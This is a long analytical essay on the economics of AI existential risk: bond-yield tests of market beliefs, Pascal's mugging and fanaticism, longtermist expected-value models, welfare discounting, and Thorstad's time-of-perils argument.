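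Even if the theory is right, the test can detect only strong expectations. The reason follows from a point made by Andrews and Farboodi (2025), in *Pricing Transformative AI*, who treat "doom" and "bliss" as equivalent for bond prices. A bond is worthless to its owner if humanity is extinct, and nearly worthless if everyone already has all they want. If investors see a probability p that one or the other will happen before a 30-year bond pays out, they will demand an extra yearly return of about

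−ln(1 − p) ÷ 30.

At p = 50%, the effect on interest rates is 2.3 percentage points, which would be hard to miss. At 10% it is only 0.35 points, and many ordinary events could move rates that much. Low rates are therefore good evidence that investors don't confidently expect a transformation, but they can't show that investors put the chance below 10%. A 10% chance would matter a great deal to anyone deciding how much to spend on safety.

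### Bond prices when new models come out

Andrews and Farboodi looked for smaller changes in expectations. The July 2026 revision of their study, *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, tracks US government bond yields around 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 when OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or xAI released a major model. Yields fell, by more than 0.1 percentage points for some bonds, and stayed lower for about six weeks. They should have risen if investors saw each release as a step towards either explosive growth or extinction.

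To check whether this was luck, Andrews and Farboodi picked random dates within the same years 5,000 times. After adjusting for the number of bonds they tested, they calculate that chance alone would produce a change this large about 4% of the time over the 15 trading days on each side of a release. With 30 days on each side, the figure is 13%, which most economists would not count as significant. More than half of the releases came in 2025, often so close together that their effects are hard to separate.

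The pattern is clearer when they divide the releases by how the Metaculus forecast changed. Yields fell significantly for the 17 releases after which forecasters expected general AI sooner, but did not change significantly for the 13 after which forecasters expected it later. Investors therefore seem to respond to news about AI progress, but not in the direction that Chow and colleagues' simple rule predicts.

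In the simplest model, the average release lowered expected growth by about 0.05 percentage points a year, or lowered the yearly chance of doom or bliss by about 0.1 points. It would be strange if faster AI progress made investors more pessimistic about growth and less worried about extinction. Other economists have offered explanations in which good news about AI lowers yields:

- **Unequal gains.** Caleb Maresca of New York University models an economy in which AI replaces most human labour. According to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), growth rises from 2% to 11% while the safe interest rate falls almost to zero. If the gains go mainly to people who own risky assets, everyone else has more reason to hold safe ones.
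- **Safer government debt.** Hanno Lustig, with Kung and Paron, in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, argues that faster growth raises tax revenue much more than spending. They estimate that an extra 0.1 percentage points of yearly productivity growth would add $1.3 trillion to the value of US government debt. Investors would then accept a lower return, unless Congress gave the money away in tax cuts.
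- **New things to buy.** Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that growth "is not really one thing". If AI leads to a treatment that adds 20 healthy years of life, people may want to save for it even if they expect to be rich. Chow and colleagues accept that new goods could break the link with growth, though not the link with extinction.

The response of bond yields to an AI release may also depend on the type of model. In *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025), Dan Björkegren finds that yields fell around the release of closed models but rose around the release of models anyone can download. Simple accounts of AI and growth do not predict this difference.

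These explanations also weaken the original test, because if good news about AI can push rates down, low rates are no longer evidence that investors think transformative AI is far away. Researchers also can't tell from bond prices which investors expect a disaster and which expect abundance.

### Acting on a rough probability

A rough probability can be good enough for a decision. Suppose a safety measure is worthwhile if the risk of catastrophe is above 0.01%. The sceptics in the 2023 study put the risk at 0.12% and the worried group at 20%, so both should support the measure. If another measure is worthwhile only when the risk is above 5%, the two groups should disagree about it, and a better estimate would be valuable. Tests before release and research on control are probably justified even at a low risk, because they cost little compared with what a catastrophe would destroy. A long halt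 to AI development would require a much higher risk. Cowen opposes a halt but has paid for some research on making AI safer, so radical agnosticism evidently doesn't rule out inexpensive precautions.

The forecasts are less useful for deciding how to spend additional money, because they are estimates of the danger, not of how much a given project would reduce it. An expert can be right that the risk is 5% without knowing whether spending $1 billion would reduce it by a tenth or not at all.

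This gap matters most for the longtermist calculation. Greaves and MacAskill's case for giving $100 to AI safety depends on multiplying a 10⁻¹² reduction in risk by 10²⁴ future lives. Forecasters who can't agree whether the total risk is 0.12% or 20% can't tell a reduction of 10⁻¹² from one of 10⁻¹⁵, or from none.

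## Can a tiny chance of saving a vast future outweigh present needs?

If 10²⁴ lives are at stake, it hardly matters whether $100 lowers the risk by 10⁻¹² or by 10⁻¹⁵. Even the smaller reduction saves a billion lives in expectation, 40 billion times as many as spending the money on bednets. A longtermist may find it reassuring that the conclusion survives a thousandfold error, but critics distrust a method that gives the same answer almost whatever the evidence. Naudé calls it "Pascalian fanaticism", after Blaise Pascal's argument that even a small chance of eternal happiness justifies believing in God. He fears that this way of arguing will discredit the whole subject of existential risk.

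### Pascal's mugging

Naudé illustrates the problem with a thought experiment by the AI writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. A mugger who has forgotten his weapon asks Pascal for his wallet, which holds $10, and promises to come back in a few days with $1 million. If Pascal sees a 0.01% chance that the mugger will keep his word, the promise has an expected value of $100, ten times what he would hand over. (Naudé prints the chance as 0.0001%, which would make the promise worth only $1.) Someone who maximises expected value should therefore pay. If Pascal thinks the chance is lower, the mugger can promise more money.

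Pascal's best defence is to trust bigger promises less. If the mugger multiplies his offer by 1,000 and Pascal's confidence falls by a factor of more than 1,000, the new offer is worth less than the old one. Longtermists can answer that they base their numbers on how long the Earth will stay habitable and how many stars people might reach, not on a mugger's promise. One can still doubt that anything done today would affect people so far away, and that doubt may well grow with the distance.

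The numbers in Naudé's example of this fanaticism are too small. He suggests that a 0.000001% chance of trillions of digital people could override the interests of the billions now alive. But that chance of a trillion people has an expected value of only 10,000 lives, and at the same odds it would take nearly 10¹⁸ people to outweigh today's eight billion. Longtermists do use numbers that large. Naudé quotes Bostrom's claim that cutting existential risk by 10⁻²⁰ is worth a hundred billion times as much as a billion lives.

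He also fears that such calculations could persuade someone to sacrifice a billion people now for a trillion later. Greaves and MacAskill attach conditions to the duty to help the far future, so it doesn't require this sacrifice, but those conditions don't change the calculation itself.

### Why diminishing utility doesn't help

Naudé thinks longtermists misuse expected value. He proposes that they follow ordinary economics by maximising utility instead of value, discounting the future, and ignoring outcomes with very small probabilities.

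Diminishing marginal utility can protect Pascal from the mugger. Suppose he owns $10,000 and his utility is the logarithm of his wealth (γ = 1). Losing $10 would reduce his utility by 0.0010 units. Gaining $1 million would add 4.6 units, so a 0.01% chance of it is worth only 0.00046 units, and he refuses. Because logarithmic utility has no upper limit, the mugger could still persuade him by promising about $220 million at the same odds. At γ = 2, utility does have an upper limit, and no sum offered at those odds would persuade him.

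If the mugger promises to save lives, the curvature of the utility function makes no difference, because lives are simply counted, as in Bostrom's sum. For any fixed probability, some number of lives is large enough to make the gamble worthwhile. To block this conclusion, Naudé needs a limit on total value, a rule for ignoring small probabilities, or discounting.

### What it costs to refuse

There is a serious argument for putting up with fanaticism. Suppose you can save 1,000 people for certain, or a million people with a 99% chance. Nearly everyone would choose the million. Now suppose someone repeatedly offers to multiply the number of people by 1,000 in return for reducing the chance by 1% of its current value. Each trade looks as good as the last, but after 2,750 of them the chance of saving anyone is about one in a trillion. To avoid this, you have to turn down one of the trades, and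 it is hard to say which.

If total value has an upper limit, extra future lives eventually add too little to justify pursuing a tiny chance of saving them. On Greaves and MacAskill's estimate that $100 buys a 10⁻¹² cut in risk, spending on bednets does more good only if the whole future counts for less than 25 billion lives, about three times the present population. With a limit that low, the value of saving one person depends on how many others there are, so a child's death from malaria would matter less if billions of people were living happily on a distant planet. Most people would find that absurd.

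Ignoring very small probabilities creates a different problem, because small risks add up. Suppose one car journey carries a one-in-ten-million risk of death. A driver who ignored risks of that size would never wear a seat belt, even though the risk over 50,000 journeys is 0.5%. Donations add up in the same way. If people ignore anything below one in a million, nobody should give $100 to AI safety, but ten million people giving $100 each would raise $1 billion. On Greaves and MacAskill's figures, that would lower the risk from AI by one in 100,000, which is large enough to count under the same rule.

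Discounting avoids both problems by making distant lives count for very little, however many there are. But it can't help Pascal, whose mugger promises to pay within days. Discounting also implies that people matter less because they live later, which longtermists deny.

### When does the case depend on tiny probabilities?

Longtermists need to defend fanaticism only if their case relies on it. In *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, Tarsney examines whether it does, using the example of a donor with $1 million. The donor could spend the money on public health in poor countries, which would buy about 10,000 years of healthy life, or on preventing extinction, which would slightly raise the chance that humanity survives the next thousand years. Tarsney's example of the second option is research on new pathogens, but the model would apply equally well to AI safety.

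The benefit of preventing a catastrophe lasts only until a later event cancels it. Humanity might survive one danger and die out in another, or, had civilisation been lost, a new one might have arisen to replace it. If such events occur at a constant yearly rate r, the chance that the benefit still exists after t years is e^(−rt).

Tarsney deliberately chooses a pessimistic p. He supposes that if humanity devoted all its working hours for a thousand years to survival, it would improve its chances by just one percentage point. There are about 10¹⁶ of those hours, and $1 million pays for 20,000 of them, so

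p = (20,000 ÷ 10¹⁶) × 0.01 = 2 × 10⁻¹⁴.

If people stay on Earth and enjoy six billion years of healthy life each year, the donation yields about

p × 6 × 10⁹ ÷ r = 0.00012 ÷ r

years of healthy life. It beats public health only if r is below 0.000000012, or one cancelling event every 80 million years. If people settle other stars, the population grows with the cube of time, and one event every 7,400 years is rare enough. The table gives the value of preventing extinction as a multiple of the value of public health.

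| Yearly chance of a cancelling event | People stay on Earth | People settle the stars |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.000012 | 0.00034 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.00012 | 3.3 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.0012 | 33,000 |
| 1 in a million | 0.012 | 47 million |

Nobody knows which row is right, so tiny probabilities enter the calculation. Suppose you think there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that people settle the stars and, if they do, a one-in-a-thousand chance that r is as low as one in a million. That gives a one-in-a-million chance of a result 47 million times better than public health, so preventing extinction still has 47 times the expected value.

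Tarsney then adds a one-in-a-million chance that the settlers surround each star with computers that run 10²⁵ happy digital minds at a time. The ratio rises above 100 billion. Nearly all of that comes from a future with a probability of 10⁻¹², and the donation has only a 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ chance of preventing extinction. The donor is therefore relying on a chance of about 2 × 10⁻²⁶. One reviewer thought the probability of such optimistic scenarios might be as low as 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, which would make their contribution to the sum negligible. Tarsney considers this overconfident, but he admits that his own figures are partly subjective.

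The same multiplication can override moral doubts. Someone who thinks it very unlikely that extra lives add value might still have to act as if they do, because so much is at stake if they do. Philosophers disagree about whether people should treat moral uncertainty like a bet.

Tarsney concludes that the longtermist case is strong for anyone willing to maximise expected value, but that on some reasonable views of the world it depends heavily on minuscule probabilities. Naudé cites this conclusion to support his charge, but it supports only about half of the charge. On more optimistic assumptions, where $1 million lowers the risk by 10⁻⁷ and a long future among the stars is more likely than not, public health comes out ahead only if one ignores probabilities of around 10⁻⁸.

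If Greaves and MacAskill's guess about what money can do is right, the longtermist argument works even if humanity never settles other star systems. Their figures imply that $1 million lowers the risk by 10⁻⁸. With that value, the Earth-only formula gives 60 ÷ r years of healthy life, which is more than public health spending achieves as long as r is below 0.006. The benefit then has to last only about 170 years on average, counting from 3022, when the model starts. The dispute is therefore largely about p.

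In *Exceeding Expectations* (2018), Tarsney also proposes a rule, based on stochastic dominance, for when someone may reasonably ignore a small chance. One option dominates another if it gives at least as good a chance of reaching every level of total value, and a better chance of reaching some. Considered alone, a small chance of a huge gain never dominates a sure gain, because the sure gain is more likely to produce at least a modest amount of value. But people are also deeply uncertain about how good the world will be for reasons unrelated to their choice. When that uncertainty is included, saving one life for certain barely changes the odds of reaching any given level, and a small chance of saving a vast number can change them more.

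The smallest chance that people must take seriously is then very roughly one divided by the background uncertainty, measured in units of the sure gain. If the sure gain is one life and the world's total could easily turn out a billion lives better or worse, people may ignore chances far below one in a billion. This is less arbitrary than picking a cut-off. Tarsney thinks the background uncertainty is probably large enough to require work on existential risk when that work has the highest expected value, but he calls such choices borderline because other reasonable estimates could reverse the result.

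### The dismal theorem

Economists have encountered the same problem in their own field. Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, showed that standard cost-benefit analysis can place an infinite value on avoiding a disaster. He drew on 22 studies, allowed for gases that thawing soils would release, and estimated about a 5% chance of eventual warming above 10°C and about a 1% chance of warming above 20°C. He called these estimates "unbelievably crude", but his argument doesn't depend on the exact numbers.

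Weitzman's result, known as the dismal theorem, depends on a fat tail, which by his definition means that the probability of worse outcomes falls more slowly than exponentially. He expects fat tails wherever a catastrophe lies far outside past experience, because ordinary data can't rule out the extremes. The theorem combines this with the usual assumption that an extra dollar is worth more to people who consume less, where γ measures how quickly its worth rises as consumption falls. At γ = 2, an extra dollar is worth 100 times as much to people who have a tenth of today's consumption, and its worth rises without limit as consumption falls towards zero. If each further tenfold fall in consumption is only ten times less likely than the last, then each adds ten times as much as the one before to the expected worth of an extra dollar, and the total has no limit.

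| Consumption falls to | Chance | Worth of an extra dollar (today = 1) | Chance × worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/10 | 1 in 100 | 100 | 1 |
| 1/100 | 1 in 1,000 | 10,000 | 10 |
| 1/1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1,000,000 | 100 |

Each further row adds ten times as much as the one before, so the total is infinite. A dollar available after the disaster is then worth more than any sum today, however unlikely the disaster. Weitzman's own tails are fatter than those in the table, and his result holds for any γ that stays above some fixed positive number. Taken literally, his result means society should give up nearly everything it has to reduce greenhouse gas emissions.

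Weitzman didn't recommend that. He made the total finite by putting a value on the survival of civilisation, much as economists use the value of a statistical life for one person. The right amount to spend then depends on that value, which he presumed to be very large, and on how far into the tail an economist looks. He concluded that policy advice from models with thin tails deserves scepticism until those models properly account for extreme cases.

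This complicates Naudé's remedy. At γ = 2, utility has an upper limit but no lower one, so Pascal, who turns down every prize, would still give in to a threat. If he had $10,000, he would pay about $10 to remove a one-in-a-trillion chance of being left with a thousandth of a cent. Naudé acknowledges the difficulty, citing Weitzman as well as Wolfgang Buchholz and Michael Schymura, who found that expected utility lets catastrophic risk dominate every decision if people are fairly averse to risk, and gives it no importance if they aren't. Using the economist's method properly therefore doesn't guarantee a moderate answer.

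Nordhaus (2010) replied that the theorem holds only under limited conditions on the uncertainty and on people's aversion to risk. Changing either assumption in the table can make the total finite. If each further fall were 1,000 times less likely than the last, each row would add a tenth as much as the one before, and the total would be about 1.1. At γ = 0.5, the worth of a dollar would rise only about threefold per row while the chance fell tenfold, so the total would again be finite. Nordhaus accepts that standard cost-benefit analysis can't be used where the theorem's conditions hold, so he and Weitzman mainly disagree about how often they hold.

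Pindyck (2011), in *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy*, rejected the assumption about curvature, arguing that it makes little sense for the worth of an extra dollar to rise without limit. If it can never exceed 10,000 times today's worth, the rows in the table add 1, 10, 1, 0.1 and so on, about 12 in all. Pindyck also showed that a thin-tailed risk can then justify more spending than a fat-tailed one, because the chance of an ordinary disaster can matter more than the shape of the extreme tail. For example, a risk with a 1-in-100 chance of cutting consumption to a tenth, a 1-in-500 chance of cutting it to a hundredth and no chance of anything worse adds up to 21, more than the table's 12.

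Weitzman (2011) replied that he was far more committed to his basic ideas than to the formal theorem. The ideas seem the right part to keep, since Pindyck's limit removes the infinity but still leaves a strong case for insurance against disaster.

Pindyck's limit on how much one person can lose weakens the dismal theorem in the same way that a limit on total value would weaken the longtermist sum, but it is easier to defend because nobody can lose more than starvation and death would take. The number of people who could live has no similar limit below what the stars could support, so longtermists can accept Pindyck's reply and keep their conclusion.

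### A large risk and a small change in it

Growiec thinks the comparison with Pascal's mugging fails because the estimated chance that humanity goes extinct this century is not tiny, and he expects much of the danger to arrive within decades. Besides Ord's 10%, he cites a 2008 survey at an Oxford conference that put the risk from superhuman AI at 5%. That survey is weak evidence, since Tarsney describes it as an informal poll of 19 participants, but later surveys of larger groups have also produced figures of several percent. Growiec suspects that the comparison appeals to people because no AI disaster has alerted them to the danger, as Hiroshima did with nuclear weapons.

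Growiec is right that a 5% risk is too large to count as Pascalian. People insure their houses against much smaller risks. But Pascal's decision depends on the chance that paying will make a difference, which for AI safety is the amount by which a project lowers the risk. Growiec says that research on controlling AI promises to reduce the risk significantly, but he doesn't estimate by how much or at what cost.

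Whether the chance is tiny depends partly on who is deciding. If a government programme could cut the risk from 5% to 4%, it would have a one-in-100 chance of preventing the catastrophe, and nobody would call that a Pascal's mugging. One person's $100 donation would contribute only a minute share of that reduction. People accept similar odds when they vote, since a single vote almost never decides a national election even though the votes together do. This reasoning supports small donations to a programme that works, but not to one that doesn't, however many people donate.

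The answer depends heavily on how much a given amount of money would lower the risk, which nobody has measured. Suppose the risk is 5% and a catastrophe would kill all eight billion people now alive. If $1 million lowers the risk by 10⁻⁷, as one optimistic estimate that Tarsney mentions implies, it saves an expected 800 of them, while the same money spent on bednets would save about 250 people. If the risk is still 5% but $1 million lowers it by only 2 × 10⁻¹⁴, Tarsney's pessimistic figure, the money saves less than a thousandth of one expected life, and only a vast future could make the project worthwhile.

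## How much should the welfare of future people count?

Discounting is a more familiar way for economists to stop the far future from dominating a decision. They routinely discount future money, and few longtermists object. The dispute is over discounting future people's welfare.

Suppose a policy would give someone $1,000 in 2126. If incomes grow by 2% a year, people will be about seven times as rich by then, so the money will do less good than it would today. Investing $20 now at 4% a year would also provide about $1,000 by then. Both are reasons to pay far less than $1,000 for the policy, but neither applies to saving a life in 2126. Someone who dies at 30 then loses as much as someone who dies at 30 now, and lives can't be invested to produce more lives later, as money can.

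In the Ramsey rule, r = δ + γg, the term γg accounts for growing wealth. Only pure time preference, δ, lowers the weight of welfare itself, so welfare t years ahead counts for e^(−δt) of its full value. The last column of the table adds up all future years, assuming a constant population and quality of life.

| δ per year | A billion lives in 500 years count as | A billion lives in 20 years count as | A billion years of humanity count as |
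|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 607 million | 980 million | 1,000 years |
| 1% | 6.7 million | 819 million | 100 years |
| 1.5% | 0.55 million | 741 million | 67 years |

Bostrom's calculation relies on the Earth staying habitable for a billion years. Even at 0.1%, discounting removes all but a millionth of that.

### Stern and Nordhaus

Ramsey himself rejected pure time preference, writing in 1928 that discounting later enjoyments was "ethically indefensible" and came from a weak imagination. The economist Nicholas Stern took nearly the same view in his 2006 review of climate change for the British government. He thought the only good reason to give later people's welfare less weight was that humanity might go extinct first, so he set δ at 0.1% a year. With γ at 1 and growth of 1.3%, this gave a consumption discount rate of 1.4%, much lower than the rates in traditional climate models, as *Debating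 Climate Economics* (2019) explains. Stern concluded that the world should cut emissions sharply and at once.

Nordhaus (2006), in *The "Stern Review" on the Economics of Climate Change*, replied that this conclusion depended decisively on a near-zero discount rate. In the published version, Nordhaus (2007) argued that it would not hold under assumptions consistent with market real interest rates and savings rates. His own climate model at the time used a δ of 1.5% and a γ of 2, which gives a discount rate of 4.1% at the same growth rate. At that rate, a benefit of $100 a century from now is worth about $1.80 today, compared with $25 at Stern's rate.

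Only about half of the gap between the two rates comes from δ, and the rest comes from γ. We can't infer δ and γ separately from market rates, which reflect only their combined effect. A rate of 4.1% fits Nordhaus's values, but it fits a δ of 0.1% and a γ of about 3 equally well. Which pair is right matters little for climate policy but enormously for extinction, because a billion lives 500 years ahead count as 0.55 million with Nordhaus's values and 607 million with the other pair.

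The same ambiguity affects an example of Nordhaus's, which the Cato Institute's *Nordhaus vs Stern* reproduces. He imagines a "wrinkle" in the climate that will destroy 0.01% of world output every year from 2200 onwards. He says that on Stern's assumptions it would be worth paying 15% of the world's consumption today, about $7 trillion, to remove it. The simplest version of the calculation gives about 8%, which is still a lot to pay to avoid such a small and distant loss. But if γ is 2 instead of 1, and δ is still 0.1%, the answer falls to about 0.05%, because the people of 2200 will be much richer and will hardly miss the money. Someone who finds the example absurd can therefore raise γ and leave δ alone, but this doesn't help with the longtermist sum, which counts lives.

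Market rates are also questionable evidence about what society owes to later generations. Michl, in *Discounting Nordhaus*, argues that inferring the planner's preferences from returns on capital gives the planner the preferences of capital owners. Discount rates inferred from other behaviour can be very different. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Paradox of Doom*, cite a review of experiments in which adults discounted the future by about 33% a year on average, while models of the whole economy typically use about 5%. Both figures describe how people treat their own money and health, and impatience about one's own future does not justify discounting other people's lives.

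### The case against discounting welfare

Tyler Cowen, who doubts that anyone can forecast an AI catastrophe, has long opposed discounting welfare. In the 1992 essay *Against the Social Discount Rate*, he and the philosopher Derek Parfit considered the usual reasons for a discount rate: later benefits are less certain, later people will be richer, money can earn a return, and nobody should have to sacrifice too much. They accepted that these reasons matter but argued that each should enter the calculation directly, because none of them grows by a fixed percentage every year. If a forecast is unreliable, an economist can lower its probability without claiming that later deaths matter less. Parfit had earlier pointed out that at a discount rate of 5% a year, one death next year counts for more than a billion deaths in 500 years.

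The argument about investment returns fails most clearly for extinction. A fund can compensate people for a warmer climate, but after extinction there would be no one to compensate.

Moral philosophers broadly agree that δ should be zero. Mogensen, in *The only ethical argument for positive delta*, suggests that philosophers may have overlooked reasons that depend on who is choosing, such as a parent's reason to put their own child first. A generation might likewise favour its children and grandchildren over more distant descendants. Parfit had objected that family ties don't excuse inflicting grave harm on strangers, and that the discount should stop growing at some point, since people have no closer tie to strangers in the 25th century than to strangers in the 30th. The first objection is weaker for extinction than for pollution, because many people doubt that never coming into existence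 harms anyone. The second still applies, and if the discount stopped growing, the welfare of a vast future population would still carry enormous total weight.

Others defend a small δ as an allowance for risk, as Stern did. *Principled Utility Discounting Under Risk* argues that it is rational to discount future utility to allow for events outside the planner's model, and that the resulting rate will usually be lower than people's actual discount rates. But such a rate is a forecast. Stern's 0.1% a year implies a 9.5% chance of extinction each century and about a one in 22,000 chance that humanity survives another 10,000 years. Anyone unsure of that forecast shouldn't discount at a constant rate.

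Uncertainty about the discount rate can greatly affect how much future welfare counts. Weitzman (2007), in *A Review of The Stern Review on the Economics of Climate Change*, was sceptical of Stern's low rate but stressed that economists are much less sure which interest rate to use for climate change than they seem. Suppose the right δ is equally likely to be 0.1% or 1.5%. The average weight on welfare 500 years ahead is then about 30%, the same as with a single rate of 0.24%. The further ahead one looks, the more the lowest plausible rate dominates the average. Not everyone accepts this method, because it treats a disagreement about ethics like a bet, but under it even modest doubt about discounting can restore much of the weight on welfare in the far future.

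### A catastrophe within twenty years

Discounting does little to reduce the weight of a danger that is close. At 1.5% a year, lives lost 500 years from now count for about a two-thousandth of their full weight, while lives lost 20 years from now count for 74%. For this reason, Growiec concludes that someone who discounts should prefer helping people now to reducing risks in the far future, but should still give priority to AI, which he expects to become transformative within 40 years. At 1.5%, lives lost 40 years from now still count for 55% of their full weight.

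Growiec doesn't think this settles the ethical question, and his argument for AI safety doesn't depend on the answer. Longtermists make a claim about how people ought to value the future, so evidence that people are impatient can't refute it. He also allows that impatience may be short-sightedness.

Discounting greatly weakens the longtermist case in the bednet comparison, but does not always overturn it. On Greaves and MacAskill's estimate that $100 lowers the risk by 10⁻¹², spending on AI safety does more good than spending on bednets only if the future counts for more than 25 billion lives. With eight billion people alive at a time, each living 80 years, the whole future counts for 100 billion lives at a δ of 0.1%, 10 billion at 1% and 6.7 billion at 1.5%. AI safety therefore does more good than bednets only at 0.1%, Stern's rate, and by a factor of four, compared with 40 trillion without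 discounting. If the risk is Ord's 10% instead of 0.1%, and the same spending removes the same share of it, AI safety does more good at all three rates.

### The paradox of doom

Growiec's later work with Klaus Prettner suggests that taking the danger seriously has a less comfortable effect. In their model, a population faces a constant yearly chance M of extinction. While humanity survives, each person also faces a constant yearly chance m of dying, whatever their age. People discount the future only because of these two risks.

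A purely selfish person gives weight (1 − M)ᵗ(1 − m)ᵗ to utility t years ahead, where M is the annual risk of human extinction and m is the annual risk of dying from other causes. This is a discount rate of roughly M + m, since such a person does not care whether they die alone or with everyone else. Someone who cares equally about all their descendants can ignore m if births replace deaths, because a child will enjoy what the parent misses. Extinction would leave no descendants, however, so this person still discounts at rate M. In the long run, so does a planner who adds up everyone's welfare.

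Suppose m is 1% and people learn that M is 1% instead of 0.1%. For the selfish person, the weight on utility 50 years ahead falls from 58% to 37%. For the person who cares about descendants, it falls from 95% to 61%. Both then see less value in anything whose benefits come slowly, including research that might prevent extinction. Growiec and Prettner call this a paradox because a greater danger weakens the incentive to reduce it.

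The effect depends on uncertainty about when humanity will die out. If everyone knew that this would happen in 2100, people in the model would discount the years before then only for their own chance of dying. The result also requires the population to grow more slowly than the rate at which extinction risk discounts the future. At an M of 0.1%, population growth of 0.2% a year would make the expected total infinite, though Growiec and Prettner note that other reasons for discounting would probably prevent this.

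They allow one exception, for measures that people believe will lower M. This exception covers most of what matters for AI policy, because people fund safety research only if they believe it reduces the risk. A milder form of the paradox remains. With a constant population, the whole future is worth 1/M years of present welfare, so permanently halving M from 1% a year adds 100 years, while halving it from 0.1% adds 1,000. The same proportional cut is worth less in the more dangerous world, though 100 years of everyone's welfare is still a large gain.

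Growiec and Prettner suggest that their result helps explain why humanity spends so little on preventing catastrophes. This seems doubtful today, because they also say that governments behave as if M were about zero, and a risk that people ignore can't make them impatient. The paper is better read as a warning that publicising the danger could backfire unless people also hear of a way to reduce it. It offers no evidence on whether people who come to fear extinction save or invest less.

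The assumption of a constant M also fits AI poorly. Growiec himself describes transformative AI as a filter that humanity either passes or doesn't. If most of the danger falls within a few decades, surviving those decades is worth far more than the formula implies.

### What if the danger never passes?

David Thorstad reaches a similar conclusion without discounting welfare at all. In *High risk, low reward*, he starts from a model that Toby Ord had used. Each century of human life has the same value v, every century carries the same risk r of existential catastrophe, and every such catastrophe is extinction. The chance of surviving i centuries is (1 − r)ⁱ, so the expected value of the future is

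V = v[(1 − r) + (1 − r)² + (1 − r)³ + …] = v(1 − r)/r.

At a risk of 20% per century, the future is worth four centuries. At 0.1%, it is worth 999.

Now suppose someone cuts this century's risk by a fraction f, from r to (1 − f)r, and leaves later centuries as they were. The chance of getting through this century rises by fr. Getting through it is worth v/r, which is this century's v plus the v(1 − r)/r that lies beyond. The gain is therefore

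fr × v/r = fv.

If every century carries the same risk of extinction, the value of cutting this century's risk by a given fraction doesn't depend on how large the risk is. Cutting a 20% risk by a tenth lowers it by two percentage points, and survival is worth five centuries on average, so the gain is a tenth of a century. Cutting a 2% risk by a tenth lowers it by only 0.2 points, but survival is worth 50 centuries, so the gain is the same. Even removing all of this century's risk is worth just one century, however long humanity might last with luck, because later centuries remain as dangerous as before.

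A project that reduces this century's risk by a fixed number of percentage points, instead of a fixed fraction, is less valuable when the risk is high. Removing 0.1 points is worth half a century if the risk per century is 0.2%, but only a 200th of a century if it is 20%. So people who think humanity is in great and lasting danger have less reason than optimists to believe that safety work has astronomical value. A lasting risk of 20% per century works like a discount rate of 0.22% a year, about twice Stern's, so opponents of longtermism who accept such a risk may not need pure time preference.

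The gain of fv can still be large by ordinary standards. If a century of human life amounts to 10 billion lives, $1 billion of safety work would save as many people as the same money spent on bednets if it removed one 40,000th of this century's total risk. Greaves and MacAskill guess that it could remove 1% of the risk from AI, which is enough if AI accounts for at least one 400th of the total. If the reduction is as small as Tarsney's pessimistic guess, the work would save far fewer people than bednets. Thorstad accepts that reducing existential risk may be quite valuable at present, but disputes that it is astronomically more valuable than, say, relieving poverty.

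He also tests whether the astronomical values return if future centuries become more valuable. Suppose the value of a century grows with the cube of time, as it might if people spread through space in every direction. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth is then worth about 60 present centuries if the risk is 20%, and about 73,500 if it is 2%. Fast growth therefore mainly strengthens the case for reducing risk among those who think the risk is low. Permanent safety measures help less than expected. If every century has the same value and the risk starts at 20%, cutting it by a tenth in every future century is worth 0.56 of a century, and cutting it by nine-tenths is worth 45.

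### What if the danger does pass?

The result changes completely if the risk is high now but falls sharply later, a view that Thorstad calls the time of perils hypothesis. Suppose the risk is r for N centuries and then drops to q for good. Cutting this century's risk by a fraction f is now worth

fv[1 − (1 − r)ᴺ] + fr(1 − r)ᴺ⁻¹ × v(1 − q)/q.

The first part is never more than fv. The second is the extra chance of reaching safety multiplied by the value of a safe future, which can be very large. The table shows Thorstad's results for a 10% cut in a risk of 20%, as multiples of the value of the present century.

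| Later risk per century | Danger lasts 2 centuries | 10 centuries | 20 centuries | 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 2.8 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 26.9 | 3.0 | 0.1 |

Safety work has astronomical value only if the period of high risk is short and the risk afterwards is very low. Someone with a 20% chance of dying on each day of a single weekend, and little risk afterwards, should do almost anything to survive it. If the same daily risk lasted a year, they would almost certainly die, and might do better to enjoy the time they had left.

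Thorstad finds little evidence that the risk will fall so far. Carl Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will become wise enough to manage its technology, but neither explains in much detail why this should happen or how much safer it would make us. Thorstad considers the example of greater international unity. China and India each have over 15% of the world's people, so a world government would have less than seven times as much reason as either of them to prevent extinction. It would have only twenty times as much reason as a country with a twentieth of the world's people. A fall in risk from 20% to 0.1% is a 200-fold reduction. The comparison is loose, since twenty times as much reason could produce a larger or smaller fall in risk, but it shows how much Sagan and Ord leave unexplained.

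Settling other planets would protect people from asteroids and supervolcanoes. But Ord puts the existential risk from all natural causes this century at about one in 10,000, and the total existential risk at one in six. An AI that could take control of the Earth would probably take over a small colony on Mars too. Settlements around distant stars might be safer, but they are many millennia away, too late to help during a short period of danger.

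Thorstad considers Leopold Aschenbrenner's economic model, in which richer societies spend more on safety, one of the best arguments that existential risk will fall. He doubts it partly because it treats consumption as the source of danger, while most people who fear extinction blame technology. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum post *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* thinks the model's conclusion depends mainly on the assumption that safety research reduces risk exponentially and quickly.

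Longtermists who worry about AI can also answer that a superintelligence that shared human aims might end the period of danger by managing every other risk. Thorstad mentions this answer but leaves it aside. Growiec, too, expects superhuman AI to make humanity less vulnerable to other threats. The result would be a short period of danger followed by low risk, which is the version of the hypothesis that the longtermist argument about AI depends on most. But nobody has evidence that such a system would work, and one powerful enough to prevent every catastrophe could also make its own mistakes permanent.

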